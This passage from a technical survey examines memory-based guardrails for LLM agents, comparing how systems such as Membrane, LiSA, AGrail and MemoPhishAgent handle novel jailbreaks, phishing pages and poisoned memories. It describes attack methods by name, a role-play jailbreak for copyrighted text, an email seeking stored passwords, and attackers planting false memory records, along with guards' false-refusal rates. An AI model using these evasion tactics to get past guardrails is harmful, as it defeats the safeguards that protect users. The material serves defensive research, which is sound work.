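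*ALRPHFS* (Xiang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) starts with harmful trajectories from R-Judge and reduces each to a short pattern, such as following a third party's instructions to gain unauthorized access. After near duplicates are removed, one model invents variations that might escape the patterns, and another revises the patterns that fail. If a revision makes detection worse, the system restores the previous version.

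They also include harmless cases that look like attacks, which SED's loop lacks. In one case, an agent received an email asking for stored passwords and reported the email to the user without obeying. The system flagged this at first because its pattern covered any handling of such a request. The revised pattern covers only carrying out the request. Removing the whole practice stage raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 21.8% to 34.6% and the share of harmless cases flagged from 21.7% to 34.8%.

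When the agent is in use, ALRPHFS blocks an action immediately if it closely matches a risk pattern, and reasons at more length about everything else. A close match can therefore block an action but never clear one, unlike a vote in MemoPhishAgent. Without the longer reasoning, the attack success rate rose to 52.1%, because many attacks did not match a pattern closely enough to be blocked.

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) starts from three general aims, keeping information confidential, accurate and available, and needs no past attack. Before the agent acts, one model retrieves the safety checks stored for similar actions and revises or adds to them. A second model carries out the checks and deletes any that are redundant or would block legitimate work. AGrail then saves the remaining checks for the next similar action. If the agent is about to move a file, for example, a check might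 be whether the destination already has a file with the same name.

On a test of web agents, AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 95.6% accurate without memory, 96.5% with a frozen memory and 99.1% with one that kept updating. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the figures were 67.9%, 70.9% and 84.1%. Both models gained more from continued updating than from the frozen memory, whereas most of SED's benefit came from its early rules. When the test used websites from different domains, however, most of Claude's improvement came from the frozen memory. Its accuracy was 89.7% without memory, 93.9% with the frozen memory and 94.6% with the updating one.

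The researchers also tested AGrail on a benchmark about access to hospital records, using its memory from the web benchmark. Le and colleagues did not test this kind of transfer. Performance did not fall with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell by 5.6% with GPT-4o, so the old checks did little harm in the new setting, but they did not improve AGrail's results.

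## Where stored cases stop helping against novel threats

New attacks vary widely in how much they share with stored cases. How much memory helps depends on whether the new part is the page, the method behind it, or the setting in which the agent works.

### Four grades of novelty

| Grade | Invented example | Old verdict | Old investigation | Distilled rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known campaign | The gift-card scam with another shop's logo | Usually applies | Applies | Applies |
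| New surface on a known method | A parcel notice whose button leads to a password form | Weak evidence | Applies, if the search finds it | Applies, if it describes the method |
| New method | A gift-card page that gives only a phone number, where a person asks for the password | Right only by luck | Applies in part | Applies only if very general |
| New setting | The password trick in a calendar invitation | Does not apply | Applies only if the agent has suitable tools | May apply or mislead |

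When a threat looks different from earlier ones, the record of how an agent investigated a similar case is a better guide than the verdict it reached, but a search by topic may miss that record. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) addresses this with rules that describe an attack's "wrapper", the way it packages a request, and leave out the topic. Each rule is meant to cover other harmful goals in the same wrapper.

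A new method of attack is harder to recognize from stored cases. In the phone scam, the agent has no button to follow and never hears the conversation, which is the decisive evidence. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail in production, points out that an attack in a new form matches none of the stored rules, and that a system can store an attack only after encountering it. Le and colleagues concede that Self-Evolving Defense may also do worse on attacks that differ substantially from past failures.

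Old experience can help or harm an agent in a new setting. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) moved agents' memories between four benchmarks, none of them about security. Memory from each of the other three raised success on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, and lowered it on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. Whether memory helped or harmed therefore depended on the benchmark it was moved to, not the one it came from. The researchers could not identify which parts of the transferred behaviour caused the effect.

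### No match, partial match and false match

When a new attack arrives, the search can fail in different ways, and some are worse than others.

If no stored case matches, the agent does no worse than one without memory, apart from the time lost searching. The outcome then depends on its other defences. When researchers reworded 1,440 jailbreak prompts to evade the store in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), 16.1% no longer matched a stored case, but later checks stopped most of these, and only 1.4% of the 1,440 succeeded.

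A partial match may help the agent by narrowing its inquiry. The old gift-card cases, for example, could lead it straight to the button in the parcel notice. But they could also narrow the inquiry too much if the agent checks only what mattered last time. In MemoPhishAgent's tests, recall fell when only some neighbours matched.

A false match is the most dangerous outcome, because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the store holds five harmless pages where customers check a gift-card balance, and a phisher builds a page that resembles them. The agent retrieves all five, the vote is 5–0 for benign, and the agent never opens the second page, where an agent without memory might have found the password form.

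*STRATA* (2026) gives an example from outside security. In one group of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, the agent had to find a living thing. An agent without memory solved the task, but agents using Hermes, a memory of concrete procedures, scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. The memory returned a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal, and the agent followed it exactly.

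The remedy was to link look-alike experiences, so that a search that finds one also returns a warning about the other. This raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7. In three tasks designed as traps, the search returned the warning every time, but success still depended on whether the model followed it.

A false match can also develop over time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls one version "skill shadowing": an agent reuses a once-successful procedure even though the goal or the environment has changed. The survey adds that a library built for reuse with little effort does not retest a procedure before calling it. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) finds that earlier systems also generally pass a selected experience along without checking that its assumptions still hold.

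### How the mix of cases changes recall

A detector's recall can fall even when every part of it works as well as before. Overall recall is the average of the branch recalls, weighted by the share of attacks that take each branch:

R = w_full R_full + w_partial R_partial + w_none R_none

Here is an invented detector in a month of mostly familiar attacks and a month of mostly new ones:

| Branch | Recall | Share, familiar month | Share, novel month |
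|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 0.98 | 70% | 20% |
| Partial match | 0.80 | 20% | 40% |
| No match | 0.85 | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall recall** | | **0.931** | **0.856** |

Recall is 0.686 + 0.160 + 0.085 = 0.931 in the familiar month and 0.196 + 0.320 + 0.340 = 0.856 in the novel month. It drops by 7.5 points although no branch has become less accurate.

If the same agent without memory would find 85% of attacks in either month, memory adds 8.1 percentage points in the familiar month and only 0.6 in the novel one.

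False matches can turn this small gain into a loss. The agent counts them as full matches, so the first row of the table does not separate them from true ones. Suppose that a quarter of the full matches in the novel month are false (5% of all attacks), and that the agent catches only a tenth of these. The full-match branch then contributes 0.15 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.152, and overall recall falls to 0.812, which is lower than the agent would achieve without memory.

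A published recall figure therefore depends on the mix of attacks tested as well as on the detector. A team can watch for a change in that mix, without labelling any pages, by tracking the share of all incoming pages that takes each branch. A falling share of full matches would be an early warning, but this method would not reveal a rise in false matches.

### Membrane's two-sided cells

The guardrail in *Membrane*, published in June 2026, is a direct attempt to make memory useful against unfamiliar attacks. It judges each request before a model or agent acts on it. Its memory consists of cells, which are closer to distilled rules than to raw episodes. Each cell has the form m = (P, D, T):

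- P, the attack profile, records the attack's strategy, the action it requests and the harm it aims at.
- D, the decision criteria, pairs conditions for blocking a request with conditions for allowing a similar harmless one.
- T, the tool and action context, applies only to agents. It describes the type of action and when that action is safe.

The strategy comes from a fixed list of eight families, such as persuasion, an assumed role or encoded text, plus "other" with a free-text description. The researchers index cells by strategy so that one cell can cover the same trick on many topics.

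In one published example, an automated attacker disguised a request for a long passage from *A Game of Thrones* as a role-play about an ancient archive. The harmless counterpart asked for an analysis of a scene from the book. The guard blocked the disguised request, and the system wrote a cell titled "Role Injection: S8 Intellectual Property". The cell's blocking side covers requests that combine an assumed persona with a demand for text in a particular author's voice. Its allowing side covers analysis or criticism that doesn't reproduce the work.

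Every update starts from such a pair of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The system records whether the guard let the harmful request through, refused the harmless one or judged both correctly. A language model then chooses whether to create, update or delete a cell or leave the memory unchanged, and another writes the content. Ordinary code rejects malformed cells, near duplicates and any cell beyond the limit of 200. Unlike Self-Evolving Defense, this system records wrongly refused requests, so it can correct a cell that is too broad.

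### The critic

To judge a new request, the system embeds it, compares it with the full text of each cell, and retrieves 15 candidates. A language model acting as critic labels each candidate "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply". The guard normally receives up to five of the cells labeled "applies" or "maybe" and makes the final decision.

The critic is meant to catch false matches, but they can still reach the guard. If the critic finds no cell that clearly applies, the guard receives the five most similar candidates with the critic's labels attached. If filtering would leave nothing, the guard receives the top two. A request unlike anything in memory therefore still comes with old cells that the guard has to disregard.

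Removing the critic lowered the overall score by 1.7 points on HarmBench and 3.6 on AgentHarm. In a later test that added components one at a time, the critic contributed only 1.0 and 0.1 points. The critic also slows the guard, which took 12.89 seconds per request on HarmBench with it and 2.33 without it.

Kim and colleagues had less success with a similar step. They had a model choose the three most helpful of 20 retrieved memories for a coding agent, and separately had it rewrite memories to suit the new task. Both methods did worse than plain similarity search. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent can't easily predict at the start of a long task what it will need to know. This is easier for a guard because it can see the whole request.

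### Results on known methods

The score in these tests is called F1, but it differs from the usual measure. It is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks blocked and the share of harmless requests allowed:

F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / ((1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR))

ASR is the attack success rate, and FRR is the false refusal rate. On HarmBench, the researchers count any harmful request that the guard lets through as a successful attack, even if the model behind the guard would have refused it.

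Before the main tests, the researchers exposed the memory to other requests disguised by the same six attack methods, then froze it. The results therefore apply to new requests disguised by known methods. Membrane had a higher F1 than every other guard on all six methods, on both benchmarks. On HarmBench, between 0% and 22.3% of attacks got through, depending on the method. On AgentHarm, the share ranged from 0.9% for FlipAttack, which scrambles text, to 53.2% for PAP, which uses persuasion.

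The researchers also built the memory up in stages. These figures are averages over the six methods and undisguised requests:

| Guard | HarmBench ASR | HarmBench FRR | AgentHarm ASR | AgentHarm FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Raw past cases | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Cells without allowing conditions | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Two-sided cells, learned from pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
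| With the critic | 11.2% | 3.9% | 21.7% | 14.0% |

Raw past cases helped a little. Cells that describe the attack stopped many more attacks but roughly doubled false refusals on AgentHarm and tripled them on HarmBench. Learning from pairs removed most of these added refusals. Most of the blocking therefore comes from the description of the attack, and the two-sided design mainly keeps harmless requests from being refused.

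All of these tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. GPT-5 mini, without a guard, had a higher F1 on HarmBench than the protected Qwen model for every attack method. On AgentHarm, it scored between 51.5% and 68.4%, below the protected model each time. A stronger model may therefore need little help with harmful questions but still benefit from a guard when it acts as an agent. However, the AgentHarm tests measure whether the model describes the harmful steps, not whether it carries them out.

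### Memory from one attack, tested on another

To test transfer, the researchers filled a memory with cases from one attack method, froze it and used it against another. In the abstract, they report that cells "retain 87–88% F1". This is a ratio and not a score:

| | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the same attack method | 92.8% | 79.0% |
| F1 on a different method | 80.8% | 69.5% |
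| Share retained | 87% | 88% |
| F1 of the guard with no memory | 60.5% | 71.5% |

In the staged test (last row), memory from another attack added about 20 points on HarmBench, nearly two-thirds of the gain from matching memory, but nothing on AgentHarm. By the researchers' measure, a guard with an empty memory would "retain" 91% of its F1 on AgentHarm, more than the guard with memory from another attack.

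This comparison is rough because the staged test used a later version of the system and included undisguised requests. The gap on HarmBench is too large for those differences to explain easily. The experiment gives no evidence of useful transfer on AgentHarm.

Memory of other attacks helped least against persuasion. Memory from FlipAttack helped little against PAP on HarmBench, and memory from every other method did poorly against PAP on AgentHarm. This makes sense because scrambled text looks odd whatever its subject, while a persuasive request can read like an ordinary one.

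### An attack withheld from memory

In a more realistic test, the researchers withheld each of six attack methods in turn and filled the memory with cases from the other five, 28 pairs in total on HarmBench and 8 on AgentHarm. They then sent the guard a stream of requests that used the withheld method, mixed with harmless counterparts. The guard judged each request before learning from it, and no request appeared twice.

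Each arrow in the table goes from the result with the memory frozen to the result at the end of the stream, after the memory had been able to grow.

| Withheld attack | HarmBench ASR | HarmBench FRR | AgentHarm ASR | AgentHarm FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.2 → 16.4% | 5.0 → 5.1% | 42.0 → 23.2% | 4.0 → 10.7% |
| PAP | 46.6 → 27.0% | 2.5 → 5.4% | 73.9 → 34.5% | 5.1 → 17.0% |
| TAP | 15.9 → 8.0% | 2.8 → 4.5% | 27.8 → 14.3% | 9.1 → 15.1% |
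| ReNeLLM | 13.4 → 3.2% | 2.8 → 3.6% | 31.2 → 1.8% | 7.4 → 13.0% |
| FlipAttack | 15.0 → 0.7% | 5.0 → 4.8% | 33.0 → 6.5% | 8.0 → 17.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8 → 20.7% | 2.5 → 3.8% | 53.4 → 39.9% | 4.5 → 9.4% |

F1 improved clearly on 11 of the 12 streams, all except PAIR on HarmBench. It rose most for PAP on AgentHarm, from 41.0% to 73.2%.

For a novel threat, the figures before the arrows matter most because they describe the guard when the attack first arrives. Old cells helped on HarmBench, where an average of 23.5% of withheld attacks got through, compared with 52.8% for a guard with no memory. On AgentHarm, the old cells appeared to make the guard more lenient. The average was 43.6%, compared with 36.2% without memory, while false refusals fell from 14.3% to 6.4%. In the worst case, nearly three-quarters of the new attacks got through. The same caution applies to this comparison as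 before, and eight pairs is a very small memory.

By the end of a stream, the attack was no longer novel, because the memory had learned from up to 320 examples of it on HarmBench or 176 on AgentHarm. The improvement therefore measures how well the guard learns a new attack from repeated examples. That ability is valuable when an attacker sends hundreds of attempts, but much less so when the first successful attempt does the damage.

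The stream was also easier than real traffic because every attack came with a matching harmless request, which let the system write both sides of a cell. A deployed guard would have to create the harmless request itself, a problem the researchers leave for future work. The labels were more realistic because a separate model judged each interaction without seeing the correct answer. Substituting the true labels changed the final F1 on HarmBench by at most 1.6 points.

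### The cost in false refusals

The guard's false refusal rate on AgentHarm was 7% to 14%, much lower than the 28% to 85% of the other guards in the same test. But that result applies only to Qwen3-8B with a frozen memory. After the updates described above, the rate was 9.4% to 17.6%. With four other open models and a frozen memory, it ranged from 11% to 48%. Some of those models also let most attacks through. With OLMo 3 7B, 85% of PAP attacks on AgentHarm passed the guard.

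The low false refusal rates on HarmBench partly reflect easy questions. Three of the researchers rated how harmful a sample of the harmless requests looked, from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.23. The researchers therefore tested the guard on two outside collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On XSTest, the guard wrongly refused 16.0% of requests without the memory and 9.1% with it. On OR-Bench-Hard, the memory lowered the share from 56.9% to 33.5%. Even with that improvement, a guard that refuses a third of such requests would frustrate many users.

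A guard trained on the same cases stopped more of the withheld attacks than the memory-based guard, but it also refused more harmless requests. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the five known attacks and tested it on each withheld attack from HarmBench. On average, 0.9% of the attacks got through, compared with 12.7% for the memory-based guard at the end of its streams. The trained guard refused 17.5% to 20.4% of the harmless requests, while the memory-based guard refused 3.6% to 5.4%. On OR-Bench-Hard, the trained guard refused 94.1%.

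The researchers conclude that training made the guard stricter in general but did not teach it to recognize the new attack. An operator might still prefer the trained guard where missed attacks do far more harm than refusals, but memory looks like the better choice for an assistant that mostly handles ordinary requests.

### Do new attacks recombine old methods?

*Membrane* assumes that new attacks are mostly new combinations of a limited set of known techniques. If so, a memory indexed by technique should eventually cover most of what attackers try. The paper cites *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, in which Dabas and colleagues (2026) report reconstructing unseen attacks from small combinations of earlier skills.

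*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) offers some independent support. It labelled jailbreak conversations by technique, and most received more than one label. Role play was the most common ingredient in combined attacks, with 331 occurrences. But this only shows that attackers combine techniques. Annotators working from a list of known techniques will tend to describe an attack in those terms, even if it contains something new.

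The categories are also so broad that almost any new attack counts as a known method. Membrane's list, for example, has a single family for all 40 persuasion techniques that PAP draws on, from appeals to authority to small requests that lead to larger ones. This breadth makes the premise easier to defend but less useful, because a cell about one kind of persuasion may not help with another.

The withheld attacks test the premise more directly. If old techniques covered everything, the frozen memory should have done about as well as the one that kept learning. It did for PAIR on HarmBench, but for PAP on the same benchmark, F1 was 69.0% with the frozen memory and 82.4% after learning. The premise seems to hold well for some jailbreaks and poorly for others, at least when the memory is this small.

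Even with a complete set of stored techniques, an agent could still fail to retrieve the right one. An attack that combines two known techniques may not closely resemble the stored case for either, and its parts may each look harmless. These tests also cover only jailbreaks written in English, so they don't establish whether new phishing pages or prompt injections recombine old methods to the same degree.

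### Detecting that an episode no longer applies

All of these systems would benefit from a reliable way to tell when an old case doesn't fit. EpicStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how difficult this is. Each player in the game sees only part of the map. Wu and Hu (2026) tested the agent with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2025.

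EpicStar's memory holds 4,592 episodes from five games that a simpler program won. Each episode records the time, the state of the game and the action. At every step, the agent looks up episodes from the same moment in those games and ranks them by how far they differ from the current state:

difference = 0.5 × scaled number of items that differ + 0.5 × scaled number of values that differ

The agent retrieves the three closest episodes and takes the action from the best one. At set intervals, the language model examines recent events, proposes new actions, and adds them to a queue. The agent uses a queued action only if the remembered action is empty and enough time has passed since it last used one from the queue.

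This procedure doesn't test whether the remembered action suits the situation. The scaling makes the problem worse because it compares the candidates only with each other. The best candidate ranks first even when all of them are poor, and no threshold rejects it. If the opponent does something that never happened in the five stored games, the agent can keep following an old plan as long as that plan supplies an action.

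Fresh reasoning still helped, especially in harder games. Using GPT-4o mini, EpicStar won 67.5% of its games at the easier of two difficulty levels with fresh reasoning and 60.0% with memory alone. At the harder level, it won 30.0% with fresh reasoning and 17.5% with memory alone. Each figure comes from 40 games, so the harder-level results are 12 wins and 7 wins. The difference could be partly chance, but it fits the idea that memory alone works less well against tougher opponents.

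Wu and Hu acknowledge that the agent may fit its play too closely to the opponents in its memory. They say that detecting when an episode no longer applies is an open problem, particularly against "genuinely novel adversaries".

One approach is to flag inputs that seem unfamiliar. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats unseen jailbreaks as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the guard's training data, and updates the guard's weights when it detects them. After these updates, its median F1 on familiar prompts was still 85%. But harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic may never trigger the detector, as *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out.

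A detector of this kind can therefore help when nothing in memory matches, but it is weakest against false matches, where the new attack looks familiar. To catch those, the agent has to check the fact the old verdict depended on. For the harmless gift-card pages, that fact was where the button led, so the agent has to open the second page, which uses up part of the time that memory was supposed to save.

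## Wrong memories and how far to trust a stored case

A stored case can mislead an agent even if its verdict was right at the time. A wrong verdict can do more lasting damage, because the agent may copy the mistake and then store the copy as a new case.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely three agents imitate their records of past tasks. One agent answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one classified network traffic. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

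The correlation alone doesn't prove that agents copy, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. A test on the driving agent gives better evidence. The researchers let it retrieve the same records but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and its performance improved immediately.

### How mistakes spread

Experience-following is useful when the old output was right and suits the new task. Xiong and colleagues describe two ways it goes wrong. In error propagation, a mistake in a stored case leads to a similar mistake on a new case. The agent stores the new mistake too, so the wrong records multiply. In misaligned replay, a retrieved case looks similar to the new one but is a poor guide to it, even if the old verdict was correct. For example, a harmless gift-card page is a bad precedent for a scam that imitates it.

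Checking cases before storing them limits error propagation, but it can't prevent misaligned replay, because the cases that cause it can be correct and pass the check. The researchers therefore also delete a record if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and the average score on those tasks is too low.

### A network-intrusion agent

The agent that classified network traffic is the closest of the three to a security system. It read statistics about the traffic between devices, such as its duration and rate, and assigned it to one of 34 categories, nearly all of them types of attack. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, retrieved three past cases each time, and started with 100 records. Xiong and colleagues tested it on 1,200 cases:

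| Memory | Accuracy | Final number of records |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60.25% | 100 |
| Stores every case | 60.00% | 1,300 |
| Stores cases that a language model approves | 60.67% | 1,083 |
| Stores only verified cases | 63.33% | 860 |
| Stores only verified cases and deletes unhelpful records | 67.67% | 755 |
| Stores and deletes according to the language model | 53.08% | 1,115 |

Storing everything gave the agent 1,200 more records and three fewer correct answers than the fixed memory. Verification and deletion together gave it 89 more correct answers. The verified results are a best case because the researchers simulated a careful human checker by comparing each answer with the known label, which a deployed agent would not have.

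The language model was a weak evaluator. The store sizes show that it approved 983 of the agent's 1,200 answers, although only 728 were right. At least 255 wrong answers therefore entered memory.

When the same model guided deletion, the agent performed worse than if it had never stored a new case. In that run the model approved at least 1,015 answers, although only 637 were right, and it approved more answers as the agent became less accurate. Xiong and colleagues explain that a weak evaluator sometimes removes good examples.

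Deleting records that the agent rarely uses is safer because it needs no evaluator. Removing records that the agent had retrieved at most once in 300 cases shrank the verified store from 860 records to 148 and lowered accuracy only from 63.33% to 61.83%. Using both deletion rules left 82 records and an accuracy of 63.50%. As in MemoPhishAgent's pruning test, a small store kept most of the benefit.

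### A change in the mix of tasks

Xiong and colleagues also tested what happens when the kind of task changes. They sorted the tasks into three groups by similarity and presented one group after another, so that the agent's recent records suddenly became less relevant. Performance generally stayed close to its level without the shift. The driving agent did better under the shift when it stored verified cases and deleted nothing.

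This result is weak evidence about new attacks. The test covered the hospital and driving agents but not the intrusion agent, and the tasks changed only from one ordinary kind to another. The memories that adapted also relied on known correct answers, which a security team usually lacks when a new attack first appears. The attacker may also have designed the attack to resemble harmless traffic.

### Reversed verdicts in MemoPhishAgent

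Chen and colleagues tested the phishing detector with wrong records. They stored 100 cases in which the agent had reported the highest confidence and checked each one by hand. They then reversed some of the verdicts and tested the agent on 500 other links.

| Stored verdicts reversed | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.926 | 0.966 |
| 25% | 0.843 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
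| 50% | 0.749 | 0.882 | 0.901 |

Chen and colleagues also describe a condition with 75% of the verdicts reversed, but its results are missing from their table. The omission is unfortunate because a majority vote should do the most harm in that condition. If only a quarter of the stored verdicts are right, a majority vote among five is right about 10% of the time.

The results with half the verdicts reversed are surprisingly good. A vote among such verdicts is a coin toss, but recall was still above the 0.637 of the agent without memory. The overall scores suggested earlier that a vote decides about four-fifths of phishing pages. If that were true here, with votes among five cases and a recall of 0.64 on the remaining pages, the expected recall would be:

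- 25% reversed: 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.845
- 50% reversed: 0.8 × 0.500 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.528
- 75% reversed: 0.8 × 0.104 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.211

The estimate for 25% almost exactly matches the published figure, but the estimate for 50% is far too low. Precision is also too high for a system that often votes at random, since random votes would flag half of the harmless pages put to a vote. Perhaps few pages had enough matches for a vote because the store held only 100 cases. If so, the close agreement at 25% is a coincidence, and the test understates the damage in a larger store, where votes are more common.

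The top row is also doubtful. It matches the main SocPhish result to four decimal places, even though the main test used different links and a different store. The table's caption names another data set, DynaPD. If the researchers copied the row from the main test, part of the drop at 25% could come from the smaller store. The fall of more than nine points between 25% and 50% is more reliable evidence that wrong verdicts do harm.

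In a full match, the stored verdicts alone decide the case, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that memory "cannot directly force misclassification" doesn't hold there.

### LiSA's cautious lower bound

One protection is to ignore a record until it has proved right several times. *LiSA*, published in May 2026, applies this to the rules of a guardrail. The guardrail itself never changes. Users report its mistakes, and at the end of each day a stronger language model turns the new reports into a few general rules, each a recommendation to allow or refuse a type of request. LiSA counts the cases that support each rule (s) and those that contradict it (c).

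The simplest measure of a rule's reliability would be its success rate, s / (s + c). But a rule that has been right once out of once would then score 100%, the same as one that has been right 50 times out of 50. LiSA instead asks how low the rule's true reliability could plausibly be:

confidence = the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how likely each possible reliability is, given the counts. Before any evidence arrives, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The 5% quantile is the value that the true reliability exceeds with 95% probability.

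For a rule with no failures, the probability that its reliability is below x is x^(s+1). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a simple formula:

confidence = 0.05^(1/(s+1))

| Successes, with no failures | Success rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.549 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.94 |

LiSA shows a rule to the guardrail only if its confidence is at least 0.55, so a rule with no failures needs five successes and a rule with one failure needs seven.

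The system also writes narrower, local rules for situations where similar cases have different correct answers. For instance, telling others that a friend attended a public lecture may be fine if it was an ordinary talk but not if it was a meeting of a fringe group. These local rules skip the confidence test because they are meant to warn the guardrail that the answer depends on a detail. If LiSA finds no usable rule of either kind, the guardrail decides alone.

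### LiSA's results with wrong labels

The researchers simulated five to ten days of use on two privacy benchmarks and AgentHarm. At the end of each day, every system received the cases it had misjudged, with the correct labels. In some runs the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of these labels at random. They compared LiSA with AGrail, with general rules in the style of ReasoningBank, and with Synapse, which retrieves individual corrected cases. The table gives the final average F1:

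| Memory | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Corrected cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules did much better than individual cases when the labels were correct, but slightly worse when 20% of the labels were flipped. This is because a wrong rule can affect many requests, while a wrong case affects only similar ones. The value of rules over raw cases, compared earlier, therefore depends on how reliable the labels are.

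The confidence test mattered mainly when labels were wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.854 without the test, 0.883 with a test based on the plain success rate, and 0.917 with one based on the lower bound. With correct labels, removing the test lowered the average only from 0.962 to 0.959, while removing the local rules lowered it to 0.931.

The simulated errors were easier to handle than real ones are likely to be. Flips were independent, so they tended to cancel out, while real users may share a misunderstanding and report it repeatedly. Simulated users also reported every mistake and never complained about a correct decision, but a real user may well report the guardrail's correct refusal as an error. The researchers acknowledge that real reports may be late, correlated or systematically wrong.

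LiSA's starting counts also weaken the protection. The system credits each new rule with every report from the same day that has the same label. If users report six wrongly allowed requests in one day, each about a different problem, a new rule for refusing one of them can start with six successes and no failures. It would pass the test at once, although five of the reports had nothing to do with it. Counting only reports that match the rule's subject would be more accurate.

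### Why a rare threat has little evidence

Even with perfect counting, the lower bound delays rules for new attacks. The first report of an attack gives its rule a confidence of 0.22, well below the threshold. If the attack appears once a week and every report is correct, the rule comes into use only after the fifth attack, about a month later. Until then, the guardrail has to recognize the attack without the rule. A rule for a common attack could reach the threshold in an afternoon if LiSA updated that often.

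The formula can't distinguish a correct rule about a rare attack from a mistaken rule based on one bad report, because both have the same counts. An operator could set a lower threshold for rules that refuse requests than for rules that allow them, so that one report would be enough to refuse a request but not to allow it. This would catch some rare attacks earlier but also cause more false refusals. LiSA supports separate thresholds, but its tests don't establish how well they control this trade-off.

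*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distribution to encourage agents to try little-tested memories. Its system, BEAM, estimates a Beta distribution for each memory's usefulness on the current task, draws a random value from each distribution, and gives the agent the memories with the highest draws. A memory that has succeeded once has a wide distribution, so it occasionally draws a high value. If plain counts set the distributions, that memory would outrank one with 97 successes in 100 tries about 8% of the time, and the agent would learn more about it.

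BEAM raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score on five reasoning and programming benchmarks from 48.2% to 53.4%. Acting on an untested rule to see whether it works is riskier in a guardrail than on these benchmarks. A guardrail could gather evidence more safely by recording what the rule would have decided, without acting on it, and later comparing that decision with the correct label.

### Checking the case behind a lesson

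Besides counting a record's successes, an agent can test it by looking at the evidence behind it, which is possible even if there is only one case.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, studied 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and looked for the cause:

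| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 |
| It applied a valid lesson in the wrong situation | 41 |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| It followed one lesson when memory held a better one | 28 |
| No visible link to memory | 171 |

Memory contributed to 52% of the failures. In one case, the agent was relying on a stored rule that a household task was complete once an object stood beside a lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule, not a record of that run.

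WikiTrace links every lesson to a summary and the full trajectory of the run it came from. The agent is prompted to consult these if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links added. Of the tasks it usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links added.

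Part of this is chance, since rerunning the agent without memory made it fail 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. None of the tasks involved attackers. Still, the approach suits rare threats, because a security agent that retrieves a single old case can check whether the evidence supports the verdict and whether the new page has the same feature. For a rule about gift-card scams, for example, it could find that the decisive fact was the second page's address.

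Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. A faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the agent stores the resulting trajectory, and a later summary of that trajectory can recreate the rule. Deleting the original rule leaves the trajectories it shaped in memory. The researchers found associations between old and new rules that fit this account but don't prove that one caused the other. In the puzzle tests by Zhang and colleagues, rewritten lessons accumulated errors in a similar way.

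Wang and colleagues respond by storing only trajectories and outcomes. Their agent writes fresh guidance for each task if past results suggest it will help, then discards it afterwards. The method had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On ScienceWorld with Qwen3-Coder-Next, it succeeded on 52.6% of tasks, compared with 43.8% for stored trajectories, 34.0% for stored rules and 36.3% for both. The method reduces the problem, but a mistaken trajectory can still mislead the agent.

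### Protecting the store from false records

The wrong records discussed so far were accidental, but attackers can also plant false ones in an agent's memory to influence its later decisions. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with MemoPhishAgent's memory after deployment, so their test of reversed verdicts does not measure resistance to a deliberate attack.

One defence is to check records before storing them. Membrane, the guardrail with two-sided cells, checks new cells in code, but this can't detect a cell that is well-formed but false. A judge can try to catch such errors, but the intrusion agent's results show how much a weak judge lets through.

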